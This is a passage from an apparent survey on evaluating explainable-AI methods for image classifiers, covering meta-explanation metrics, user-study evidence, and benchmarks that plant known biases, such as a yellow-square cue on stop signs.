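A suitable metric may already exist in the literature. The most thorough place to look is *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations without human participants. The reviewers read 866 publications in full and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work, and classified each group by the quality it measures, how much it interferes with the data or the model, and the type of explanation it suits.

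The review covers five types of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples, simple surrogate models that imitate a complicated one, and natural language. Several of these can describe a model as a whole, such as a surrogate model or a set of typical examples for each class, so the review includes explanations at the level of a dataset. But none of the five types is a division of the dataset into prediction strategies, which is what SpRAy produces.

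The classification also does not distinguish between metrics for single explanations and metrics for whole models. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, since a score for single explanations "can be easily aggregated" into a global one. They are right about attribution methods, where the average faithfulness over 1,000 heatmaps is a meaningful figure. Averaging does not help with clusters because, as in the example of the three analysts and their 100 heatmaps, it evaluates the heatmaps but not the report based on them.

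The review's list of qualities is more useful because it shows what a proper yardstick would have to measure. The review places localisation under plausibility, which concerns human expectations, and keeps it separate from fidelity, which concerns the model's true reasoning. It treats fidelity, which comprises correctness and completeness, as the foundation of all evaluation. A meta-explanation would be correct if the model uses every strategy the explanation reports, and complete if the explanation reports every strategy the model uses. Measuring either requires knowing the model's strategies beforehand. The review does have a category for metrics that require specially prepared data or models.

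### Outputs without a common unit

Knowing the true answer would still leave a problem of format. The methods that count as meta-explanation, or that compete with it, return different kinds of things. SpRAy returns groups of pictures. Concept methods return directions inside the network. Other discovery methods return keywords or whole sentences. Suppose that four methods all examine a horse classifier that is known to rely on the copyright tag. With invented figures, their results might look like this:

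| Output | Result for the copyright tag | Natural way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 40 pictures, 36 of them with the tag | Share of pictures with the tag: 0.90 |
| Concept vector | A direction in one layer of the network | Cosine with a reference direction for the tag: 0.90 |
| Keywords | "fence", "text", "meadow", "copyright", "rider" | Words that fit the tag: 2 of 5 |
| Sentence | "Horses are recognised by lettering at the lower edge" | A judge's verdict: correct |

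The two values of 0.90 measure unrelated things. The first is a proportion of pictures, and it would be the same whether the dataset had 36 tagged pictures or 360. The second means that two directions differ by about 26 degrees, and whether that is close depends on the layer and on how the reference direction was trained. Two fitting keywords out of five may be a poor result or an adequate hint. The sentence is correct but doesn't indicate how many pictures it applies to, which the cluster shows at least in part.

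One could convert the outputs to a common format by having each method mark every picture as "uses the tag" or "does not". A cluster needs almost no conversion, and a concept vector needs a threshold. Keywords and sentences need a second model to match text to pictures, and its mistakes count against the method under test. A sentence that describes the tag exactly could rank below a mediocre cluster because the matching model is bad at spotting small print.

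## Hand-picked examples and the judgement of users

No single score works for clusters, concept vectors and sentences, so researchers who introduce a discovery method often present a few of its best findings and let readers judge them. Explainable AI research in general has relied heavily on such evidence. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. It found that 33 percent offered only examples, 58 percent included a quantitative test, and 22 percent included a user study. Domain experts took part in fewer than a quarter of those user studies, so about one paper in twenty tested its method with them.

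Papers that offered only examples became less common over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent. Many of the quantitative tests counted in the 58 percent were narrow. In 73 papers they covered a single quality, often coherence, which means agreement with what people already believe. A coherence test measures how plausible an explanation seems to readers without checking the explanation against the model.

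More recent counts look similar. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness and 11 percent included a user study. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, their answers matched the model's 88 percent of the time. The drop in user studies from 22 to 11 percent may not be real, because the two reviews covered different conferences and used different counting methods.

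Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They identified 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also mentioned some form of human testing there, and 128, or 0.7 percent of all the papers, had run a human study. This is best read as a lower bound, because the count misses papers that describe their user study only in the main text.

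Even researchers who want to test properly have no agreed standard to meet. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, compared fifteen surveys and grouped their criteria under eleven headings. They found no threshold for an acceptable explanation under any heading, and most of the criteria that concern users were subjective. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 of whom said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

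### What a chosen example proves

One example is enough to prove that SpRAy can find a cue nobody was looking for, as it did with the aeroplane cluster that had relevance along the picture borders. But we can't estimate from it how often SpRAy finds such cues, misses them, or flags cues the model doesn't use.

Suppose researchers try two methods on 50 models that each have one hidden cue. One method finds the cue in 45 models and the other in 5. The researchers can still show five excellent examples for each method, and a reader who sees only those examples would think the methods equally good. The examples also leave out any false discoveries.

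Another weakness of examples is that people judge them by how they look. Nauta and colleagues collect several warnings about this. A strange explanation may come from a model that has learned something strange or from a faulty explanation method, and nobody can tell which by looking. A sensible-looking explanation may be just as misleading. Some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture, and a viewer may take the outline of a horse as evidence that the model recognised the horse.

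Papers are presumably most likely to report Clever Hans strategies that are surprising and easy to name. A model's reliance on a watermark makes a better figure than its response to a certain texture in the upper background, even if the texture affects more predictions.

### How selection produces convincing findings

The number of clusters makes all this worse. Suppose an analyst runs SpRAy on 20 classes and divides each into 5 clusters, which gives 100 clusters to look through. Suppose also that none of them corresponds to a real strategy, and that a reviewer finds a meaningless cluster convincing 5 percent of the time. On average, 5 of the 100 clusters will convince the reviewer. The chance that at least one does is

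$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4 percent. The analyst is almost certain to have something to show, although there is nothing to find.

The 99.4 percent figure assumes that the verdict on each cluster is independent of the others. That isn't quite realistic, since clusters from one class come from the same pictures and the same person may judge them all. The average of 5 doesn't depend on this assumption. If the reviewer always gave the same verdict on all five clusters of a class, there would be only 20 independent verdicts, and the chance of at least one convincing cluster would fall to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

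In practice some clusters will be real. Suppose 4 of the 100 are, and the reviewer accepts all 4. If 5 percent of the other 96 also look convincing, the reviewer accepts 4.8 meaningless clusters on average. More than half of the accepted findings are then false, and a reader who sees three of them in a paper cannot tell which are false. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 32 clusters per class would give 32,000 clusters, and at the same 5 percent rate up to 1,600 would be meaningless but convincing. An analyst who also tries several grids or layers has even more to choose from.

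The 5 percent is invented, but researchers could measure the real rate by mixing in fake clusters of randomly drawn heatmaps and counting how often reviewers see a common strategy in them. A paper could also state how many clusters its authors looked at before choosing the ones in the figures.

### Asking people for their opinion

In user studies, people who did not develop the method judge it, which removes one source of bias. The strength of the evidence depends on the task participants are given.

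In the weakest design, researchers ask participants for an opinion. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 human studies used questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Other studies had participants compare the new method's explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors. Thirteen of the papers did not report the number of participants.

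When a model is biased, asking users how much they trust it can favour explanations that hide the bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports studies in which 818 non-experts looked at visualisations of biased models. Participants' trust was 0.44 standard deviations higher when the model was actually less biased, but it also rose by 0.19 standard deviations when the bias was only less noticeable and the model had not changed. If researchers ranked meta-explanations by the trust they inspire, a report that hid the copyright tag could beat one that exposed it.

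Löfström and colleagues recommend measuring appropriate trust instead. Participants see a series of predictions and decide which are correct, so they gain nothing by trusting the model blindly. This is a clear improvement, although a Clever Hans model is hard to detect this way as long as its cue keeps producing correct answers.

### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for experiments of this kind. Each participant went through three training sessions. In each session, they saw five pictures with the model's prediction for each and, depending on their group, a heatmap. They then predicted the model's output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps matters because participants could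 otherwise get the answer from a heatmap without learning how the model works.

The score compares people who trained with explanations to people who trained without them. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for picture $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has seen $K$ training pictures with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has seen the same pictures without them, then

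$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall utility score summarises this ratio over the three sessions. It depends on how well participants predict the model's output, including its mistakes.

Colin and colleagues used three tasks. In the bias task, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the strategy task, a model distinguished the leaves of two plant families that untrained people can hardly tell apart. In the failure task, a network trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. About 240 people per task passed the screening, roughly 30 for each of six attribution methods and two comparison groups. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and the other saw a control map that marked eye-catching regions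 of the picture regardless of the model.

| Heatmap shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

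(An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no heatmap.)

The best heatmaps helped a great deal on huskies and wolves. In the last session, people who had trained without heatmaps correctly predicted an average of 62.9 percent of the model's outputs on 7 pictures, compared with 84.1 percent for people who had trained with Grad-CAM. The gains were smaller on the leaves, and no method helped on the foxes.

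The researchers also checked whether a faithfulness score could have predicted these results. They used a deletion test, which works much like pixel flipping, and found at best a weak relation, possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful methods scored among the best on faithfulness. The similarity of the highlighted regions was a better predictor, as people learned little when the heatmaps for both classes pointed to parts that looked alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the ears matter helps little if the two foxes differ in the shape of their ears.

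This explanation is only a hypothesis based on a correlation across three tasks, but it matters for SpRAy because a cluster of heatmaps that all highlight ears would leave the analyst with the same question. Copyright tags and blue borders are easier to interpret because the analyst can identify them almost entirely from their position in the picture.

The design would suit meta-explanations well, because participants have to learn a general rule and apply it to new pictures. Colin and colleagues tested only heatmaps for single predictions, but researchers could give one group a SpRAy report instead. They would have to choose the test pictures carefully. Suppose the copyright tag appears only on horse pictures and the model gets all the ordinary pictures right. A participant who thinks the model recognises horses will predict every output correctly, and so will one who knows about the tag.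 The report that exposes the tag therefore gets a utility of 1, as if it were worthless. It can improve predictions only on pictures that have a horse or the tag but not both, such as a sports car with the tag. In the husky task, Colin and colleagues dealt with this problem by making half of the model's predictions wrong.

Rare strategies are also hard to detect in user studies. If a cue decides 2 outputs in 100, knowing about it can change a participant's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on a representative sample, and an experiment with 30 people per group could easily miss that.

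### Recognising a biased model

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a model's bias to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a misleading cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a model as biased if adding the cue to a picture of another class switched the prediction to the linked class more than 85 percent of the time. They classed it as normal if no cue did so more than 10 percent of the time.

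They first compared heatmaps by computer, using a measure of visual similarity called SSIM that is 1 for identical images. For models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, four gradient-based attribution methods gave these results:

- On X-rays with the tag, the biased model's heatmaps were fairly close to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag (0.65 to 0.81).
- The normal model's heatmaps on the same X-rays were also moderately close to that ideal (0.46 to 0.61), although the model did not use the tag.
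- When the cue was a blurred background, the biased model's heatmaps hardly resembled the ideal one (0.13 to 0.21).

The results for the normal model strengthen the doubt about the watermark in the Bayesian LRP papers, because heatmaps can evidently highlight lettering that a model ignores. But Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, so this doesn't show that LRP makes the same mistake.

The researchers imitated an analyst who doesn't know about the tag by comparing the two models' heatmaps on X-rays without it. High similarity would mean that the analyst gets no warning. Similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth, guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. That seems too strong for the three lower values, which count as weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The heatmaps did differ, but we can't tell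 from the similarity values whether a person would notice or whether two normal models would differ just as much.

The second part of the study put the question to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend it for use) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers told one group about possible misleading cues and left the other uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores from TCAV (the standard test based on concept activation vectors), the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. These were the median ratings:

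| Shown to participants | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Biased model, uninformed | Biased model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that uninformed participants did not clearly reject the biased model with any explanation, and that informed participants did so only with TCAV. This is right, but the table is a little more favourable to explanations than the paper's title. Uninformed people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the biased model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations apparently made people more cautious. But a rating of 3 doesn't show that anyone found the cue, and the medians are rough. Informed people who saw only predictions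 even preferred the biased model.

This result applies directly to concept tests such as TCAV, because somebody has to propose the cue. It applies less to SpRAy, a discovery method that goes through every picture in a class, including those with the cue, so the analyst doesn't have to pick the right ones. But the analyst still has to notice what the pictures in a cluster share, and could easily overlook a slight blur. Adebayo and colleagues also looked at ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones into candidate concepts. Its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

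### The reply: information that people cannot see

Within months, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argued that the similarity measures were hard to interpret and impossible to compare across types of explanation. In a toy test of the measure for known cues, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images usually score far below 0.1, so the two teams probably scaled their images differently. Either way, the raw values are hard to rely on without a baseline.

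Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a neural network classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a biased model, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 0.5.

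Every type of explanation beat guessing. On flat shapes, heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the cue, and influential training pictures scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On rendered three-dimensional scenes, heatmaps scored from 0.99 to 1.00. Concept-based explanations did worst, scoring from 0.57 to 0.74 over both datasets. A person would see nothing suspicious in the heatmaps of three-dimensional scenes that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the linked class, yet the classifier identified the biased models from them at least 98 percent of the time.

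These findings are compatible with the user study, because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can use the information in explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether explanations contain that information. Their classifier also had an advantage over an analyst with one unfamiliar model, since it learned from 140 models whose status was known and which had the same cue as the test models. It could detect that a model was biased without identifying the cue. Still, the result suggests that people, rather than the explanations, may be the main limitation, and that a computer could find patterns in heatmaps that nobody would see by eye.

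### The missing test of dataset-level explanations

None of these experiments gave people a meta-explanation. No user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to show people clustered explanations and measure whether they identify a model's strategies, although one may exist under another name. Yet *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still calls finding clusters of inputs that a model classifies by a shared strategy "a crucial question in explainability".

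The closest recent study, *FaCT* (2025), concerns single concepts. It introduces an image network whose decisions can be traced to internal concepts. Participants saw the ten pictures that activated a concept most strongly and judged whether the concept was interpretable. For 200 of the concepts, the researchers prepared one version with heatmaps and one without, and no participant saw both. With 38 complete responses spread over ten sets of questions, about four people judged each item. The study could show whether people see a common theme in ten pictures, but not whether they see the right one or could piece together a model's strategies from many such concepts.

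*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports a test without participants. It applied three methods for explaining whole models to cat-and-dog classifiers, some of which had learned a planted bias involving dark animals. The explanations contained hints of the bias, but the researchers judged that it would be hard to discover from the pictures alone without knowing how the model had been trained. Their judgement is informative because they did know, but it is still only their own impression.

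Older results are not encouraging either. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to identify the features that biased a model trained on synthetic pictures, which is close to what a reader of a meta-explanation has to do. People given concept-based explanations, or counterfactual explanations showing how an input would have to change to alter the output, did no better than people given no explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) tested LRP, the method SpRAy usually starts from. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of that study, the heatmaps improved people's understanding of a model but were of limited help in predicting its output on new pictures. Clustering might make up for this by showing many similar cases side by side, but that would have to be tested.

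### In defence of qualitative evidence

Findings can still have value without a benchmark. The claim that an aeroplane classifier used the padding at the picture borders, for example, does not depend on SpRAy's success rate. Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding, and the aeroplane score changed. That experiment would support the claim just as well if the idea had not come from SpRAy.

An intervention test also solves most of the selection problem. It doesn't matter that the analyst picked the most striking of 100 clusters, provided that the test uses new evidence and could have failed. An analyst who ran a weak test on all 100 clusters and reported only the successes would still have the problem, because a 5 percent error rate would produce about 5 false positives. But chance is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the model no longer recognising a horse once the tag is removed.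 One confirmed finding may be enough for a company that wants to know whether its model has a particular flaw, but it doesn't show how many other flaws the method missed.

A broader argument is that researchers should be free to build methods now and worry about evaluation later, as happened in deep learning, where working systems came long before any theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss this objection to their position and reply that deep learning, unlike explainability, always had a clear measure of progress, because everyone could see predictions getting better. Their survey gives the other side some support, since 44 percent of respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly and another 32 percent moderately. But these are the opinions of people who chose to answer a survey about explainability, and the researchers point out that practitioners can be enthusiastic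 about explanations they misunderstand.

People also still have to decide whether a cue is legitimate, which can be harder than it is for a copyright tag. Adebayo and colleagues leave this decision to domain experts, and mention a model that detected hip fractures partly by the type of scanner. If a hospital uses one scanner mainly for emergency patients, the type of scanner does carry information about fractures. An intervention test can establish that the model uses this information, but a clinician has to decide whether the model should use it.

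## How a bias with a known answer is planted and checked

An intervention test can confirm a finding an analyst has proposed, but it can't reveal the findings the analyst missed. Experimenters can count misses by planting a bias, so that they know in advance what an explanation method should find. They put a misleading cue into the training data, check that the trained model relies on it, and only then test whether the method finds it.

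### The recipe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a cue that is irrelevant to the task, such as a coloured square.
2. Choose the class that receives the cue and the share of its training samples that carry it.
3. Train the model on the altered data.
4. Prove that the model uses the cue, by adding and removing it and measuring the output.
5. Run the explanation method and compare its report with the planted cue.

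In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) planted a cue in pictures of traffic signs. The pictures came from LISA, a collection of video frames from a moving car, and fell into five classes, including stop signs. The cue was a yellow square, like a sticky note, at the bottom of the sign. They made three versions of the training set, with the square on all, half or a fifth of the stop signs.

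The share of stop signs that carry the yellow square determines what a network has to learn. If the square is on every stop sign and nowhere else, a network can reach a perfect training score by looking for yellow squares. If it is on half of them, a square still guarantees a stop sign, but a network that detects only squares will miss the other half. It can reach a low error only if it also learns to recognise the sign.

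Experimenters should also train a control model on the unaltered pictures. If the explanation method indicates that this model also relies on yellow squares, that result is a false discovery, and the method's success on the biased model is weaker evidence that it can detect the bias.

Planted cues are simpler than natural ones. The yellow square always has the same colour, shape and position, while a natural cue might be a texture, a slight blur or the lighting. A method that finds the square could easily miss these. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a bright square that a model demonstrably relies on will probably do no better on a subtle cue.

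Experimenters can make the task more realistic by adding artificial features to real pictures. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a public leaderboard of explanation methods, describes a dataset of brain scans from healthy adults with three to five artificial lesions added to each. A model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The lesions look like real changes in white matter, but their exact positions are known. In this dataset the lesions are the correct signal for the task, but the same technique would work for planting a bias.

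### What the data contain and what the model uses

Planting a cue in the data doesn't guarantee that the model learns to use it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. Data-level ground truth is the set of features that determine the label. Model-level ground truth is the set of features that influence the trained model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong rule.

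An explanation can sound sensible and still be completely wrong about the network. When every stop sign in the training set has a yellow square, the octagon and the square identify the class equally well, and a network could learn either or both. An explanation that highlights the octagon and its lettering would make sense to a person but would be false if the network used only the square.

A meta-explanation describes a model, so an evaluation needs the model-level truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtain it by intervention. They divide an input $x$ into components, remove one component $S_j$, and record how much the model's output falls:

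$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

If the "stop" score is 12 with the square and 6 without it, the square's importance is 6. This number depends only on the model's behaviour, not on any heatmap.

Interventions also help answer the objection that training may produce a different strategy from the one intended. A network trained on the yellow squares might have learned "yellow square at the bottom", "anything yellow" or "sign with a covered lower edge". All three rules give the same answers on the training pictures. Experimenters can tell them apart by moving the square, changing its colour or replacing it with a yellow circle. Until they do, they can't fairly mark a report of "something yellow" as right or wrong.

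### Proving that the model uses the cue

If an explanation method fails to report the square, either the method is bad or the network never used the square. The fourth step of the recipe is critical because only independent proof of use can rule out the second possibility. Gautam and colleagues tested each network on stop signs that all had the square and on stop signs without it. They also trained a network on a fourth dataset, in which 15 percent of the stop signs had the square and the label "speed limit". Here the square is a backdoor, a cue that an attacker plants to trigger a wrong answer.

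| Training data | Accuracy on stop signs with the square | Accuracy on stop signs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | 100% | 6.5% |
| Square on half of them | 100% | 94.6% |
| Square on a fifth of them | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| Square on 15%, labelled "speed limit" | 1.0% | 96.0% |

The first row leaves little doubt. Without the square, the network recognised only about one stop sign in fifteen.

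The second row is much harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points, so the square apparently made the difference for about one stop sign in nineteen. This doesn't settle how far the network relies on the square, because the network could recognise nearly all the other stop signs without it. Removing a cue only shows whether the model needs it, and a model with two sufficient cues needs neither, however strongly it responds to each.

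In an invented example, two networks classify a sign as a stop sign if its score reaches 5. Both give 6 points for a clear octagon with lettering and 4.5 for a faded one. Faded signs make up 5.4 percent of the stop signs. Network A adds 6 points for a yellow square, and network B adds 1.

| Picture | Score in network A | Score in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign with the square | 12 | 7 |
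| Faded stop sign with the square | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Clear stop sign without it | 6 | 6 |
| Faded stop sign without it | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Speed-limit sign with the square | 6 | 1 |

Both networks recognise 100 percent of stop signs with the square and 94.6 percent without it, as in the real experiment. But network A classifies any sign with a yellow square as a stop sign, while network B hardly responds to the square. A discovery method that reported "yellow square" as a separate strategy would be right about A and misleading about B.

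The intervention in the last row of the invented example would show whether the network relies on the yellow square. Experimenters should put the square on signs from other classes and count how many the network now classifies as stop signs. They should repeat this with a grey square, since any patch could change the prediction just by hiding part of the sign. A complementary test covers the lettering and the octagon's edges but leaves the yellow square visible. Adebayo and colleagues used a rule based on the first test to decide which of their X-ray and dog models counted as biased.

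Recording scores instead of accuracies also helps. Removing the square lowers network A's score by 6 points and network B's by only 1. However, many networks output probabilities, and the probability of "stop" could be above 0.99 with and without the square in both networks.

The backdoor experiment is closer to a decisive test, because the square and the sign indicate different answers. Adding the square to stop signs reduced accuracy from 96.0 to 1.0 percent, and the network classified most of them as speed limits, so the square evidently overrode everything else on the sign. The backdoor network never saw a square on a picture labelled "stop", so its 96.0 percent accuracy on plain stop signs is roughly what ordinary training achieves. The network in the second row of the table, which saw the square on half of its stop signs, recognised plain ones almost as well, at 94.6 percent.

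Experimenters who have proof that a network uses a planted feature can detect a wrong explanation. The networks in this study were ProtoPNets, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples called prototypes, ten for each class. They produce heatmaps that show where each prototype matches the picture. In the heatmaps for the network trained with the square on every stop sign, only two of the ten prototypes appeared to have learned part of the square. Deleting those two cut accuracy on signs with the square from 100 to 21.6 percent. When the researchers then retrained the last layer, accuracy on these signs rose to 88.8 percent, while accuracy on plain signs stayed at 38.2 percent. The remaining eight prototypes must therefore have contained information about the square too.

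Gautam and colleagues also propose their own heatmaps, which apply LRP to each prototype. For the network trained with the square on half of its stop signs, these heatmaps mark the square for all ten prototypes. This agrees with the deletion result, but because the heatmaps use LRP themselves, they can't serve as proof that the network uses the square in a test of LRP or of a method built on it, such as SpRAy.

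### Known answers for single predictions

Most benchmarks with known answers test explanations of single predictions. They are relevant here because building each one required a way to establish what the model really uses.

The simplest test uses addition. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, receives a sequence of numbers and learns to output the sum of the two that are marked. For the sequence 0.2, **0.5**, 0.9, **0.3**, the answer is 0.8. A correct attribution gives 0.5 and 0.3 to the marked numbers and zero to the other two. If the network is accurate on thousands of new random sequences, it is almost certainly adding the marked numbers, so the data-level and model-level truths are practically the same. The drawback is that most real tasks leave more room for other strategies.

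*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses pictures instead. It builds on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with questions about them, such as what colour a certain object is. Its 10,000 test scenes each show 3 to 10 simple objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. They come with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or locating several. The software that generates each scene also records which pixels belong to the objects relevant to the question.

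This design has two advantages over ordinary photographs. The background is the same in every scene, so it contains no clue to the answer. Different questions about the same scene also have different answers in different places, so a method that always highlights the most conspicuous object will do badly. The pictures are unmodified, which avoids the problem of damaged images in pixel flipping.

Arras and colleagues proposed two scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls on the right pixels, and Bykov and colleagues later used it for their digits. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the relevant object covers and measures the share that lie on the object. If the object covers 50 pixels and 40 of the 50 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, the score is 0.8. Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on a Relation Network,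 which was among the best designs at answering CLEVR questions, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons.

But the pixel masks are data-level truth. They mark the objects a network ought to use, and the researchers have to assume that an accurate network does use them. This assumption is more reasonable here than for photographs of horses, but a low score could still mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the network reached the answer in some other way.

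*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) replaced this assumption with interventions. The researchers designed cartoon-like birds with exchangeable parts: 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. They used 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as classes. Because the pictures are computer-generated, they can produce the same bird without its beak and measure how much the model's score falls.

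Removing a beak would normally create a picture unlike any the model was trained on. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the 50,000 training pictures. A bird with missing parts may fit several classes, so during training every class that has all the remaining parts counts as equally correct.

They then compare the parts' true importance with the importance an explanation gives them. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two for picture $n$, the score for $N$ pictures is

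$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. An explanation that swaps the two most important of the five parts but ranks the rest correctly has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a score of 0.95.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. All of them were weak on correctness, which this score measures. The methods were fairly good at finding the important areas but unreliable at ranking them. BagNet had the best overall score. It evaluates small patches of a picture separately and combines the results, so a heatmap can describe it more accurately than it can describe most networks. An LRP variant for transformers came second, although LRP ranked poorly for faithfulness in LATEC. That rank depends on the models and metrics involved.

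The study also found the same problem with ProtoPNet that the stop-sign experiment did. A prototype match is supposed to show that part of the bird in the test picture looks like part of a stored bird. But the two patches shared a bird part in only 510 of 1,000 matches, and about a quarter of the patches in the test pictures did not touch any bird part.

FunnyBirds partly solves the problem that different explanation methods produce outputs with no common unit. Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation into a list of important parts, a score for each part, or both. For example, a heatmap's score for the beak is the sum of its relevance values over the beak. They admit that the conversion isn't equally fair to all types of explanation and that there may be no single correct way to do it.

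Removing one part at a time also has a limitation, which they acknowledge. It treats the model as if it processed each part separately, so if either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a bird, both get an importance of zero. The half-marked stop signs have the same problem, and experimenters can solve it only by also removing parts in combination.

The birds look artificial, but the results hardly changed when the researchers tried real backgrounds and textured parts. This gives some reassurance about those two aspects of realism, although the cues were still separate, nameable parts of a bird.

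### Features that help a model but don't predict the label

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used pictures built from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. A model has to tell pictures with a T shape from pictures with an L shape. In the simplest version, the T is always near the top left corner and the L near the bottom right. In a second, the shapes move and rotate. In a third, both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they are both lighter or both darker, or one of each. A fourth version multiplies the shape with the background instead of adding it. Each version has three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, and photographs.

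The researchers trained up to three types of network on each of these 12 datasets and tested 16 attribution methods. For comparison, they added four "heatmaps" that ignore the model: random noise, the picture itself and two edge detectors. These show how well a method can score without using the model at all. In the simplest task, the two shapes together cover 512 of 4,096 pixels, so spreading relevance evenly would put about 12.5 percent of it on the correct pixels, or slightly more because the blurred edges of the shapes count too.

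Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than these baselines. When the shapes moved over smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the popular methods. No method was best across all tasks, and two networks with similar accuracy could have very different heatmaps. Clark and colleagues warn that the moving shapes had to be unusually conspicuous for the networks to learn the task, which presumably also made them easy for an edge detector to find. But if a method can't beat an edge detector on a benchmark, the result doesn't show that the method's heatmaps contain any information about the model.

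Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, features that are unrelated to the label but help the model remove noise from other features. For example, the brightness of a photograph's background doesn't reveal what the object is, but a model can use it to correct for the lighting.

A linear example with two variables shows how this works. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the lighting $n$ be −3, 0 or 3 with equal probability, whatever the label is. The model receives the brightness of the object and of the background:

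$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

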